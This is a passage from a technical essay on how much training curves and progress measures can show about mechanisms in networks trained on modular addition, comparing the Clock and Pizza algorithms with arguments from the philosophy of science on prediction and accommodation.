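The figure of 0.8 in the example applies only to an early, smooth fall in restricted loss, not to the whole curve. The curve's last value repeats an ablation already included in K, and its first value is high for any network with random weights, so each has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The total fall therefore adds nothing to the odds, even though it is by a factor of more than 60 million.

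A better test is to predict how the measure changes between its initial and final values, preferably before computing it. For example, a researcher could state the epoch by which restricted loss should have covered half that distance on a logarithmic scale, then work out which epoch a rival mechanism implies. The run without weight decay is also a useful comparison.

Another control is a measure with the same fixed ends that assumes no algorithm. One could find the ten patterns across questions that account for most of the variation in the finished network's logits, keep only those patterns in the logits at each earlier checkpoint, and compute the loss. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, these patterns would probably be almost the same as the waves at the key frequencies, since five cosines explain 95% of the variance in the logits. The curve would then look much like restricted loss,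 even though its definition doesn't involve angles or trigonometric identities.

### Frequencies chosen with hindsight

The Clock algorithm doesn't determine which five of the 56 frequencies a network will use, and there are about 3.8 million ways to choose them. Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies from the trained network.

Data can support a hypothesis even when a value in the hypothesis was read off the same data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a simple example from Deborah Mayo. A teacher computes the average of a class's test scores and hypothesizes that this number is the class average. The scores support the hypothesis as well as any evidence could, even though the teacher built it from them. This is a counterexample to the view, held by some philosophers, that evidence can never support a hypothesis built to fit it because the fit was guaranteed.

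According to Mayo, the hypothesis has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. The teacher was certain to find a number that fitted the scores, whatever they were, but a wrong number would not have fitted. The claim that the finished network relies on five particular frequencies is much like the claim about the class average, because the choice of frequencies came from the data but the ablations would have exposed a wrong choice.

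Claims about earlier checkpoints are less secure, because selecting the key frequencies with hindsight can distort their apparent history. Suppose that all 56 frequencies drifted at random during the plateau, and the five that were ahead at the end became the key frequencies. A researcher would then find that these five had been rising, even though no circuit had been forming. Charting the past share prices of today's largest companies produces a similar effect. In the invented example, this possibility might raise the probability of an early fall under sudden formation from 0.1 to 0.3, which would lower the likelihood ratio for gradual formation from 8 to 2.7.

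Mayo illustrates the same danger with a study that compared many details of infants' upbringing with many later traits. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance, so a correlation picked out afterwards had not passed a severe test.

Nanda and colleagues ran one useful control, a variant of excluded loss that does not use the final choice of frequencies. A researcher could also compute restricted loss for random sets of five frequencies, or for the key frequencies of a network with different starting weights. If those curves also fell early, the early fall would be unrelated to the circuit that eventually formed. The most demanding check is to choose the frequencies at an early checkpoint and see whether they are still the important ones at the end of training.

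Hindsight matters less for the choice between algorithms. John Worrall, a philosopher of science, distinguishes the core of a theory from the free parameters it leaves open. The wave theory of light, for instance, does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark fringes the light produces after passing through two slits. Those fringes support that specific wavelength only if light is a wave, and they give little support to the wave theory itself. If the theory with that wavelength then correctly predicts the result of a different experiment, that success does support the core.

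The key frequencies are free parameters in this sense. Researchers set them using the finished network, then use the middle of the training curve as a separate test. Under Worrall's distinction, the curve can therefore count as a real prediction. But a rival algorithm that also uses a handful of frequencies would have the same parameters, set to the same values from the same network, and may predict the same curve.

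### Measures that use only the logits

Restricted and excluded loss are functions of the logits, so if two networks give the same logits on every question at every checkpoint, they will have identical losses throughout training, however different they are inside. The same is true of test accuracy and any other number that depends only on the logits. The likelihood ratio in this case is exactly 1, which follows mathematically, unlike the 0.8 in the example, which was a judgment.

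He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, develop this point into a general theory of what experiments can establish about a mechanism. They consider a claim about a system's internal workings and a certificate, a rule for asserting the claim that is wrong with a probability of at most α whatever the true mechanism is. Whether such a rule can succeed depends on the information distance between the true mechanism θ and the mechanisms that would make the claim false:

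D* = max over *w* of the lowest value over θ′ of Σₐ *w*ₐ KL(*P*ₐ under θ ‖ *P*ₐ under θ′)

Here *a* indexes the available experiments, *w*ₐ is the share of trials given to experiment *a*, *P*ₐ is the distribution of its results, and θ′ ranges over the mechanisms under which the claim is false. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals the average log-likelihood ratio per trial when θ is the true mechanism. D* is therefore the average evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to rule out, when trials are divided in the best way.

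He and colleagues prove that if D* is zero, no certificate can assert the claim with probability above α, however many trials it uses. If D* is positive, a certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average. An adaptive experiment comes close to this minimum when α is very small. At an error level of 5% and a D* of 0.01, the minimum is about 300 trials on average.

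They also constructed a pair of systems for which the distance is zero when only inputs and outputs are observed. One is a loop of four noisy units that all feed into one another, and the other is a chain in which signals travel only one way. When the experimenter reads the output, it depends on the input in exactly the same way in both systems, so no number of input-output trials can tell them apart. Yet the loop has 0.28 bits of integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as a whole, and the chain has none. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four gives the same odds after about four.

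The theory is about experiments on a given system, but its reasoning also applies to training checkpoints. If two mechanisms imply the same logits throughout training, more checkpoints on a restricted loss curve add no information about which one is present. If they imply different logits, the evidence from extra checkpoints should be discounted only partly, and restricted loss might distinguish the mechanisms. For the Clock and Pizza algorithms, we can work out from their formulas whether it does.

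The obvious remedy is to measure, at each checkpoint, a step inside the network where the rival mechanisms disagree. An internal measure can still fail to distinguish them. The Gini coefficient of Nanda and colleagues uses the embedding weights, so this discount doesn't apply to it, but it gives little evidence about how the network combines the two numbers. He and colleagues also found that leaving one unit of a four-unit system unrecorded could make mechanisms with very different integrated information produce identical data. In a five-unit network with two hidden units, no amount of passive recording of the other three could resolve the ambiguity, but setting one hidden unit by hand did.

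Their work on trained networks shows that internal quantities can also change while behaviour stays the same. They looked for the smallest set of units that carries a piece of information needed for a task. To test a set, they replaced its activity with activity from a different input and checked whether the output changed accordingly. Of 30 recurrent networks with perfect accuracy, ten needed two units to pass this test 90% of the time, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. In ten networks, the number of units needed changed between checkpoints while accuracy barely changed.

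The number of units drops from four to three when the success rate of some set of three units crosses 90%, which can happen through a tiny improvement. As with the jump in accuracy during grokking, a sudden change in the measure need not reflect a sudden change in the network.

### How many rivals fit a finished network

A trained network may be consistent with far more mechanisms than the two compared so far. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted these mechanisms for a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, the logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

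In a network that computes XOR, researchers found 85 circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. They then counted the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with the neurons' activity, and found about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each might be running. This search found 159 placements that passed every intervention test, with at least one for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible with each other.

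As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to about four gates.

A likelihood ratio of 8 is small compared with these numbers. If 45,543 explanations started out equally probable, one would need a ratio of more than 45,000 against each of the others to become more probable than the rest combined.

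The counts probably overstate the difficulty for modular addition. An XOR network has only four distinct inputs apart from noise, so many descriptions fit it. The Clock algorithm had to match the logits for 12,769 inputs, and it implied that certain coefficients should be equal, which they nearly were. Some of the 45,543 explanations also differ only in where they locate the same computation. Still, nobody has enumerated the rivals for a modular-addition network, and the Pizza algorithm is a serious one.

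Méloux and colleagues considered whether the way a network is trained might reduce the number of possible explanations for its behavior. They varied the length of training, added noise to the inputs and changed the training data. They conclude that training dynamics and generalization may reduce the number of explanations but are unlikely to solve the problem on their own. Their conclusion concerns training conditions. Tracking a measure across checkpoints provides a different kind of evidence, which could rule out some explanations if those explanations imply different training histories, but an interpretation in terms of logic gates does not imply any history by itself.

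### Assumptions about learning

The Clock algorithm describes only how a trained network adds two numbers, so it too yields a prediction about a training curve only when combined with assumptions about how networks learn. Worrall credits the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem with the general point that scientific theories consist of a core claim and more specific auxiliary claims.

The predictions about excluded loss depend on two auxiliary assumptions, that memorized answers spread evenly over the Fourier components and that weight decay gradually favours the Clock circuit over memorization. Whether a network uses the Clock does not determine whether either assumption is true.

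When a prediction fails, a researcher can therefore blame an assumption and keep the hypothesized mechanism. For example, Furuta and colleagues attribute the high restricted loss of their subtraction networks to the filter removing useful information.

Doubt about the assumptions also weakens the evidence from a successful prediction. In another invented example, a curve has a probability of 0.9 under M₁ and 0.1 under M₂ if a certain assumption about learning is true, so the likelihood ratio is 9. If the assumption is false, the curve has a probability of 0.4 under either mechanism. When the assumption has an even chance of being true, the overall probabilities are 0.65 and 0.25, and the ratio falls to 2.6.

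Researchers can recover some of the lost evidence by testing the assumptions separately. For example, they could train a network on sums with randomly assigned answers, so that memorization is the only way to fit the data, and check whether its logits spread evenly over the Fourier components.

### Does prediction count for more than accommodation?

The Clock hypothesis did not depend on earlier checkpoints, so philosophers would call the training curves use-novel evidence for it. The philosopher Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel if it did not help shape the hypothesis, even if people already knew it. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit when Einstein developed general relativity, but he did not use it to build the theory, so it could still count as a successful prediction.

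Worrall later argued that the question is whether the theorist needed the fact to build the theory, regardless of the role it actually played. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he denies that the order in which theory and evidence appear matters in itself.

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a hypothesis gains more support from predicting a fact than from accommodating one that was used to build it. Patrick Maher makes the case for prediction with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and then predicts the hundredth. Another person does the same after correctly predicting the first 99. Most people would trust only the second person's prediction of the hundredth toss, because a run of correct predictions suggests a reliable method.

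Marc Lange replied with a variation in which the 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails. In this version, the two people seem about equally trustworthy, because anyone can see the pattern. Lange concludes that prediction has an advantage in the original story because it reveals that the parts of the hypothesis belong together.

John Maynard Keynes dismissed the special virtue of prediction as "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other reasons for it, and that those reasons explain why prediction seems to add support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, Peter Achinstein similarly thinks that the appeal of prediction comes from other factors, such as how the evidence was selected. Critics also find it odd that support for a theory should depend on what its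 inventor was thinking.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, take a position between these views. They suggest that accommodation is a poor method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting the accidental noise in the data as well as the real pattern. They compare theories using the Akaike information criterion, which takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. A successful prediction is indirect evidence that the theorist did not overfit, so whether a theory predicted or accommodated the data matters only when the two theories' scores are unavailable.

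By this standard, overfitting is a small risk for the Clock algorithm, even though it was fitted to the finished network. Its formula has five coefficients and a choice of five frequencies, and it accounts for most of the variation in about 1.4 million logits. The risk is greater for the account of training, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the phases to the curves without a score that penalized extra flexibility.

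The risk can be considerable in the search for circuits in language models. A common practice is to estimate each candidate circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and report that one of them exceeds a threshold. He et al. tested this practice. When the best candidate's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, the practice falsely indicated success 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their certificates, which correct for the number of candidates, produced no false successes in 3,600 attempts.

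The philosophical debate, however, makes little difference to the choice between rival mechanisms. A curve can be entirely use-novel for the Clock algorithm and still be equally probable under its rival. Alan Musgrave's definition of novelty is more useful here because it counts a consequence of a theory as a novel prediction only if it does not also follow from the best available competitor. Mercury's orbit meets this condition because Newtonian mechanics did not straightforwardly imply it.

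Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish an explanation's accuracy, its fit to the data available when it was devised, from its fruitfulness, its fit to data not yet available. They compare the two to performance on training and test data. The comparison also shows the limit of use-novelty. Good performance on test data is a reason to think that a model has not overfitted, but two models that make the same predictions on the test data get the same score.

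### From successful prediction to a real mechanism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion from successful prediction in a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They adapt the no-miracles argument, a classic defence of the view that successful scientific theories are at least roughly true. It holds that it would take a miracle for a badly mistaken theory to keep making accurate new predictions. Likewise, they argue, if an explanation of a network correctly predicts the activity at each layer, and interventions confirm its account of what that activity represents, there is reason to believe that the network really works that way.

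Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition as an example of such an explanation. But the success they have in mind is detailed agreement with the internal activity of a trained network, which this analysis counts as part of K. A curve of restricted loss does not show layer-by-layer agreement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that the statistical tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak to justify the conclusion.

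Another reason for caution is that false theories have made impressive new predictions. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy did, and so did some of Kepler's early ideas that were entirely wrong. Some defenders of realism therefore claim only that the parts of a theory responsible for its successes are likely to be true, a position the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls selective realism.

Selective realism suits progress measures well. The prediction that restricted loss will fall early uses the claim that the answers come to depend on waves in *a* + *b* at a few frequencies, but not the claim that the network multiplies sines and cosines to produce those waves. An early fall in restricted loss therefore supports only the first claim.

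Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose rules for closing gaps of this kind. They start from the premise that every conclusion about a mechanism depends on how researchers measured it, so researchers should treat their choice of unit, such as a neuron, a circuit or a pattern across many neurons, as a hypothesis. Researchers should check that the network uses the information they find in that unit, distinguish whether a component matters from what it does, and work out how the components depend on one another. Finally, they should look for what stays the same across training runs and conditions, and revise their choice of unit if necessary.

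Hu and colleagues' rule about what a component does is the most relevant to rival mechanisms, because removing a component may have the same effect under several accounts of its role. They advise researchers to state the operation they think the component performs and to derive where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should not.

An experiment on mice illustrates the value of well-chosen interventions. Before a planned movement, neurons on both sides of a region of the motor cortex show preparatory activity. Each side might maintain this activity on its own, the two might hold redundant copies, or they might depend on each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Together, the results suggested that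 the two sides are partly redundant and that each can restore the other, which neither result could have established alone.

A comparable test during the training of a modular-addition network would start from a step where the rival algorithms require different neuron activity. Under the same stated assumptions about learning, the algorithms would have to imply different results at an intermediate checkpoint.

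## Two algorithms for modular addition that share the same frequencies

The main alternative to the Clock algorithm was found in networks almost identical to those of Nanda and colleagues. In an ordinary transformer, an attention head computes for each question how much to take from *a* and how much from *b*. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed these proportions so that every head always took equally from both. The network still learned addition modulo 59 perfectly and placed the numbers on circles. But the Clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of the two points, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to attention, and a head with fixed proportions can only average its inputs. They worked out what the network did instead and named it the Pizza algorithm.

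### Midpoints on a clock face

The Pizza algorithm places the two numbers on a circle and takes their midpoint. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies inside the circle in the direction of 2 o'clock. The midpoint of 12 and 4 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre. Both pairs add up to 4. So do 7 and 9, since 16 hours is 4 o'clock, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint somewhere on the line through 2 and 8. For pairs that add up to 5, the line is turned by 15 degrees. Each answer has its own line, and the points nearest to that line form two opposite pizza slices.

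The network has to find the line while ignoring which side of the centre the midpoint is on. In coordinates, the midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The factor in front gives the distance from the centre, and its sign gives the side. The bracket gives a direction at half the angle of the sum. To get the answer, the network must drop the sign and double the angle. Absolute values do both, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is always within 0.17 of cos 2*t*. Neurons that output only positive values can easily produce an absolute value if one responds to *x*, another responds to −*x*, and the next layer adds their outputs.

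The last step is the same as in the Clock. For each answer *c*, the logits at one frequency are

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Zhong and colleagues traced these steps through the weights of a simpler network without attention. In this network, 44 neurons performed the computation for one of the circles. When the midpoint's direction *t* varied, their combined output closely followed a wave in 2*t*, as the algorithm requires.

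### Opposite points

The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. On the clock face, 5 and 11 add up to 4, 6 and 12 add up to 6, and 1 and 7 add up to 8, but all three midpoints are at the centre, where the lines for different sums cross. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the pairs closest to opposite have a factor |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| of only 0.027, so a little noise in the logits is enough to produce a wrong answer.

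Using several circles solves most of the problem, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another. The main circles in the example network of Zhong and colleagues had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers 26 apart are almost opposite at frequency 17, but their factors at frequencies 3 and 44 are 0.53 and 0.34. With the three circles weighted equally, the correct answer's logit is about 0.90, compared with 3 when the numbers are equal. It is still the highest logit, because all three waves peak at the correct answer, but by a smaller margin.

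When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in the embedding, the network's accuracy was 32.8% overall and zero at particular values of *a* − *b*. Accuracy reached 99.7% with the three main circles and 100% with all six. Each of the other three circles was a companion to a main circle, at double its frequency. A companion adds −cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) to the logits. This raises the correct answer's logit when *a* and *b* are opposite each other on the main circle and lowers it when they are equal, which evens out the main circle's strengths and weaknesses.

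### What restricted loss keeps of a Pizza

Restricted loss is computed using only the logits' waves in *a* + *b* at the key frequencies, so its value for a Pizza network depends on how much of the network's logits has that form. The derivation below does not come from either paper. It assumes that the logits are exactly the Pizza formula summed over the key frequencies with positive weights, and that the modulus is an odd prime.

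The absolute value of a cosine has the Fourier series

|cos *x*| = 2/π + (4/3π) cos 2*x* − (4/15π) cos 4*x* + …

Setting *x* = *w*(*a* − *b*)/2 and multiplying by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) splits the Pizza's logit into separate waves:

(2/π) cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
+ (2/3π) [cos(*w*(2*a* − *c*)) + cos(*w*(2*b* − *c*))]
− (2/15π) [cos(*w*(3*a* − *b* − *c*)) + cos(*w*(3*b* − *a* − *c*))] + …

The filter keeps the top line, which is the Clock's logit multiplied by 2/π, or about 0.64. It removes the waves on the middle line because each depends on only one of the two numbers. It also removes the waves on the bottom line, which combine different frequencies in *a* and *b*, and nearly all later terms in the series. The few exceptions arise because the inputs are whole numbers, and they change the factor only slightly. For a modulus of 113, the factor is 0.6366 with or without them.

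After filtering, a Pizza network is therefore a Clock network with smaller logits. If both circuits grow steadily, the Pizza's logits must become 1.57 times as large to reach the same restricted loss, so its curve is a stretched version of the Clock's. Neither algorithm determines how fast its logits grow, so the stretch can't identify which one a network uses, and the likelihood ratio between Clock and Pizza is close to 1.

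Over all questions, an ideal Pizza network's restricted loss is never higher than its full loss. Keeping only waves in *a* + *b* averages the logits over all questions that have the same sum, and those questions share a correct answer. Because loss is a convex function of the logits, the loss of the averaged logits is never higher than the average of the separate losses. Nanda and colleagues found that their network's loss fell when they kept only the key frequencies, but a Pizza network would have passed that test as well.

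Excluded loss has the same weakness, because it would rise while either circuit formed. Removing the key frequencies from an ideal Clock gives every answer the same logit, so the loss is 4.73. In a Pizza, the waves that remain average to zero over the questions with a given sum, so by the same convexity argument the loss over all questions is at least 4.73.

The finished network contains better evidence against the Pizza. By the same series, waves in *a* + *b* make up 8/π², or 81%, of the variance in an ideal Pizza's logits. The Clock formula explained 95% of the variance in the network of Nanda and colleagues, which is too much for a pure Pizza. Companion circles could in principle raise the Pizza's 81% to 99%, because a companion of the right strength cancels the waves on the middle line. But at most one circle in that network could have had a companion, since the embedding had only six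 substantial frequencies and none of the five key frequencies is double another.

### Two measures that separate the algorithms

Zhong and colleagues compared both formulas with the logits of their constant-attention network. For each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock formula would explain about 80% for an ideal Pizza network. Because a formula for the wrong algorithm can explain three quarters of the variance in a network's logits, a good fit is weak evidence unless it is compared with the rival formula's fit.

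They also defined two measures for sorting networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity asks how the logit *Q* of an answer *c* responds to small changes in the embeddings **E**ₐ and **E**_b of the two numbers. It is the average, over a sample of triples (*a*, *b*, *c*), of

sim(∂*Q*/∂**E**ₐ, ∂*Q*/∂**E**_b)

where sim is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so a small change has the same effect whichever number it is made to, and the measure equals 1. In a product, the effect of changing one number depends on the other. For an ideal Clock with one frequency, the formula for its logits gives a similarity of cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)), which averages to zero. Gradient symmetricity thus detects how the network combines the two numbers.

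Distance irrelevance uses only the logits of correct answers. It takes the standard deviation of these logits among all questions with the same *a* − *b*, averages it over the possible differences, and divides by the standard deviation over all questions. In an ideal Pizza, questions with the same difference have the same correct logit, so the measure is 0. In an ideal Clock, all correct logits are equal, so the ratio is undefined. In a real Clock network, the correct logits fluctuate slightly, and the ratio is close to 1 because these fluctuations are mostly unrelated to *a* − *b*. The measure detects the factor |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, and the restricted-loss filter removes the variation in this factor.

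| | Ideal Clock | Ideal Pizza | Network with ordinary attention | Network with constant attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0 | 1 | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | near 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.17 |

Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a Pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock. The network with constant attention is close to the ideal Pizza on both measures. The ordinary network matches the ideal Clock less closely, especially in gradient symmetricity.

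The attention heads that Nanda and colleagues analyzed suggest why. In their network, the share of attention that each head gives to *a* is close to

0.5 + γ[cos(*w*(*a* + θ)) − cos(*w*(*b* + θ))]

with γ between 0.26 and 0.30, and nearly all the rest goes to *b*. The constant 0.5 yields the plain average of the two points, which is where the Pizza starts. The varying part multiplies waves in one number by waves in the other, and in two of the four heads this gives the products that the Clock needs. An ordinary transformer can therefore contain the starting points of both algorithms at once.

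### Attention strength and width

Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention to see when each algorithm appears. The mix is set by an attention rate, which is 0 for constant attention and 1 for ordinary attention. They trained one-layer transformers at rates across this range, then kept those that had circular embeddings and answered every held-out question correctly.

At a width of 128, the networks changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the attention rate rose. In wider networks, the change came at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues explain this by the balance between attention and the layers of neurons. In a wider network, the layers of neurons can do more, but each head still computes only one number for how much attention to pay to each position. Some networks near the boundary had intermediate scores, possibly because some of their circles worked as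 Clocks and others as Pizzas.

The boundary is only a tendency. After several attempts, Zhong and colleagues trained a network of width 1,024 with ordinary attention that had clearly learned the Pizza algorithm, with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. Knowing the architecture changes the prior odds between the algorithms, but it doesn't establish which one a particular network has learned.

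Many networks also fell outside the comparison. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy had circular embeddings by Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, and the share was 6% to 12% among networks with two to four layers. The others had embeddings that looked like lines or three-dimensional loops. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) attribute these shapes to plots that combine two directions from different frequencies. If they are right, many of these networks may also use circles.

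### Following the two algorithms through training

Zhong and colleagues plotted the logits of a network with ordinary attention at a few training checkpoints. Early in training, the logits of the correct answers depended on *a* − *b*, as in the Pizza algorithm, but this dependence gradually disappeared. They did not report gradient symmetricity or distance irrelevance for these checkpoints.

Even this limited result affects how to interpret restricted loss. If a network starts as something like a Pizza and becomes a Clock, the filter keeps 0.64 of the Clock's logits at the beginning and all of them at the end. Restricted loss can then fall smoothly, with no sign that the algorithm changed. A researcher who had identified a Clock in the finished network would probably misread the early part of the curve as a Clock gradually forming. Whether this happened in Nanda and colleagues' network is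 an open question, since they trained it on much less of the data.

Computing the two measures at every checkpoint would help to answer it, but distance irrelevance is less reliable while a network is still memorizing. Memorized answers add irregular variation to the logits, mostly unrelated to *a* − *b*. This would push the measure towards 1 and make a partly formed Pizza algorithm look like a Clock.

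The Fourier series above suggests a measure less sensitive to this noise. At each key frequency, one can divide the strength of the wave cos(*w*(2*a* − *c*)) by that of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The ratio is 1/3 for an ideal Pizza and 0 for an ideal Clock. Memorized answers should have little effect on the ratio once the circuit has grown, for the same reason they barely affect restricted loss. A companion circle would lower the ratio, so one would also need to check the embedding for doubled frequencies.

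If the Clock formed directly, the ratio should stay near 0 from the time the circuit becomes measurable, whereas if it replaced a Pizza, the ratio should start near 1/3 and then fall. Tracking the ratio over training could therefore provide evidence for one of these accounts over the other, which restricted loss does not distinguish.

### One abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem makes it possible to recover a number from its remainders after division by numbers that share no factors. For example, if a number below 91 (7 × 13) leaves remainder 3 after division by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 after division by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists.

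A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has no smaller factors, so a network cannot follow this procedure exactly. McCracken and colleagues think it follows an approximate version, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle. As with the Clock's five waves, only the correct answer scores well at every frequency. The account applies to both algorithms because it doesn't specify how the network computes each frequency's contribution.

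It also implies that a network needs few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues model the logits as a sum of equally strong waves at *m* randomly chosen frequencies. They estimate that if *m* is greater than the natural logarithm of the modulus, the correct answer's logit has at least an even chance of exceeding every other by more than 0.15*m*. For a modulus of 113, the logarithm is 4.7, and the networks of Nanda and colleagues used three to five frequencies. In experiments with moduli up to several thousand, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

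McCracken and colleagues also found that the input to nearly every first-layer neuron was close to the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* at the same frequency, whether attention was constant or ordinary. For many training settings, they could replace the neurons' inputs with fitted waves without losing accuracy.

Part of the theory, however, follows from its definitions. McCracken and colleagues prove that such neurons respond only to sets of neighbouring numbers, but they note that this holds for any neuron that follows a wave. Evidence for waves is therefore evidence for their account, but adds nothing to the case for the Chinese remainder theorem. Their experiment with a modulus of 66 is more informative, because the networks favoured frequencies that share a factor with 66, for which the sets of neighbours become exact remainder classes. An account based only on waves gives no obvious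 reason to expect this preference.

### A later test of whether the Clock occurs

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by largely the same team, goes further and argues that the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it "does not occur naturally in practice". The team grouped neurons by frequency and looked at the shape formed by each group's inputs across all questions. If attention had already added the angles, the shape should be a circle, with all questions that have the same sum at the same point, but if attention had only averaged the points, the shape should be a filled disc.

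They found a disc in both of Zhong and colleagues' example networks, including the one that was supposed to be a Clock. In each of the groups shown, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance. They then trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which input pair (*a*, *b*) activated each neuron most strongly. In most of these pairs, *a* was close to *b* once the numbers were arranged by their position on the circle. This was true with both constant and ordinary attention, and the two distributions were only about 0.02 to 0.03 apart by a standard statistical measure. Both were at least 0.17 from the distribution for a network that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together.

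This is good evidence that attention does less of the multiplication than the Clock account suggests, but weaker evidence that the two types of network are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed gradient symmetricity using every possible triple and found overlapping ranges for the two attention types. Neither measure could classify every network correctly. But on the same statistical distance, the two types were 0.78 apart in gradient symmetricity, which is not negligible given that the largest distance between any two architectures was 1.35. They also report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention respond to a wave in the sum, and they describe attention as a weak source of multiplication.

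The network that Zhong and colleagues classified as a Clock is also puzzling. If its neurons received only the average of the two points, its correct logits should be lower for opposite numbers, as in a Pizza. Yet its distance irrelevance is 0.85. Perhaps the remaining 1% of variance has a disproportionately large effect, or the frequency shown is not typical of the others. Removing this 1% and measuring distance irrelevance again could distinguish between these explanations.

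### Which claim the training curve supports

Whether the Clock and the Pizza are competing explanations depends on how detailed a claim about the mechanism is. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that implement the same standard graph search algorithm with different data structures. The programs run the same algorithm at one level of description but take different steps at a more detailed level.

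| Claim | Clock | Pizza | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer comes from waves in *a* + *b* at a few frequencies | True | True | Restricted and excluded loss |
| The correct logit does not depend on *a* − *b* | True | False | Distance irrelevance, fit of the two logit formulas |
| The network multiplies the coordinates of the two points | True | False | Gradient symmetricity, inputs to the neurons |

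The curves of Nanda and colleagues are relevant only to the claim in the top row, which both algorithms share. The alternatives at that level are memorization or a solution that isn't dominated by a few frequencies. The account of McCracken and colleagues is also at roughly this level, so the curves fit it equally well.

The more detailed claims still matter because they predict different results when someone changes the network. If a researcher forces every head in a trained network to attend equally to *a* and *b*, a Pizza network should work as before, since it only uses attention to average, while a network that uses attention to compute products should lose them and make more mistakes. Repeating the intervention at earlier checkpoints would show when the network began to depend on those products, which cannot be determined from a falling restricted loss.

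## Permutation groups: measures that behaved as predicted for a disputed mechanism

Two teams trained the same architecture to combine permutations and proposed different mechanisms, a disagreement like the one over the Clock and the Pizza. The first team had also reported that restricted and excluded loss behaved as its mechanism predicted.

### Permutations, cosets and matrices

A permutation rearranges a set of objects, such as three cards in a row. The order in which permutations are applied matters. Swapping the first two cards and then the last two turns ABC into BCA, while the opposite order gives CAB. Applying one permutation after another gives a permutation, and every permutation can be undone by a permutation. Mathematicians call a collection with these properties a group. Three cards have six permutations, and five have 120, which form the group S₅. Below, *ab* means applying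 *b* first and then *a*.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. Doing nothing and swapping the first two cards are the only two permutations that leave the third card in place, and they form a subgroup because combining them never moves that card. Applying the same permutation after each member of a subgroup gives a coset. If that permutation swaps the first and third cards, the coset contains the two permutations that move the third card to first place. The six permutations fall into three such cosets, according to where the third card ends up. Applying the chosen permutation before each member instead gives cosets that group the permutations by which card ends up in third place.

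A representation assigns a matrix to every member of a group, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining members. The matrix for swapping the first two of three cards can have the rows (0 1 0), (1 0 0) and (0 0 1). Its trace, the sum of the numbers on the diagonal, is 1, the number of cards that stay in place.

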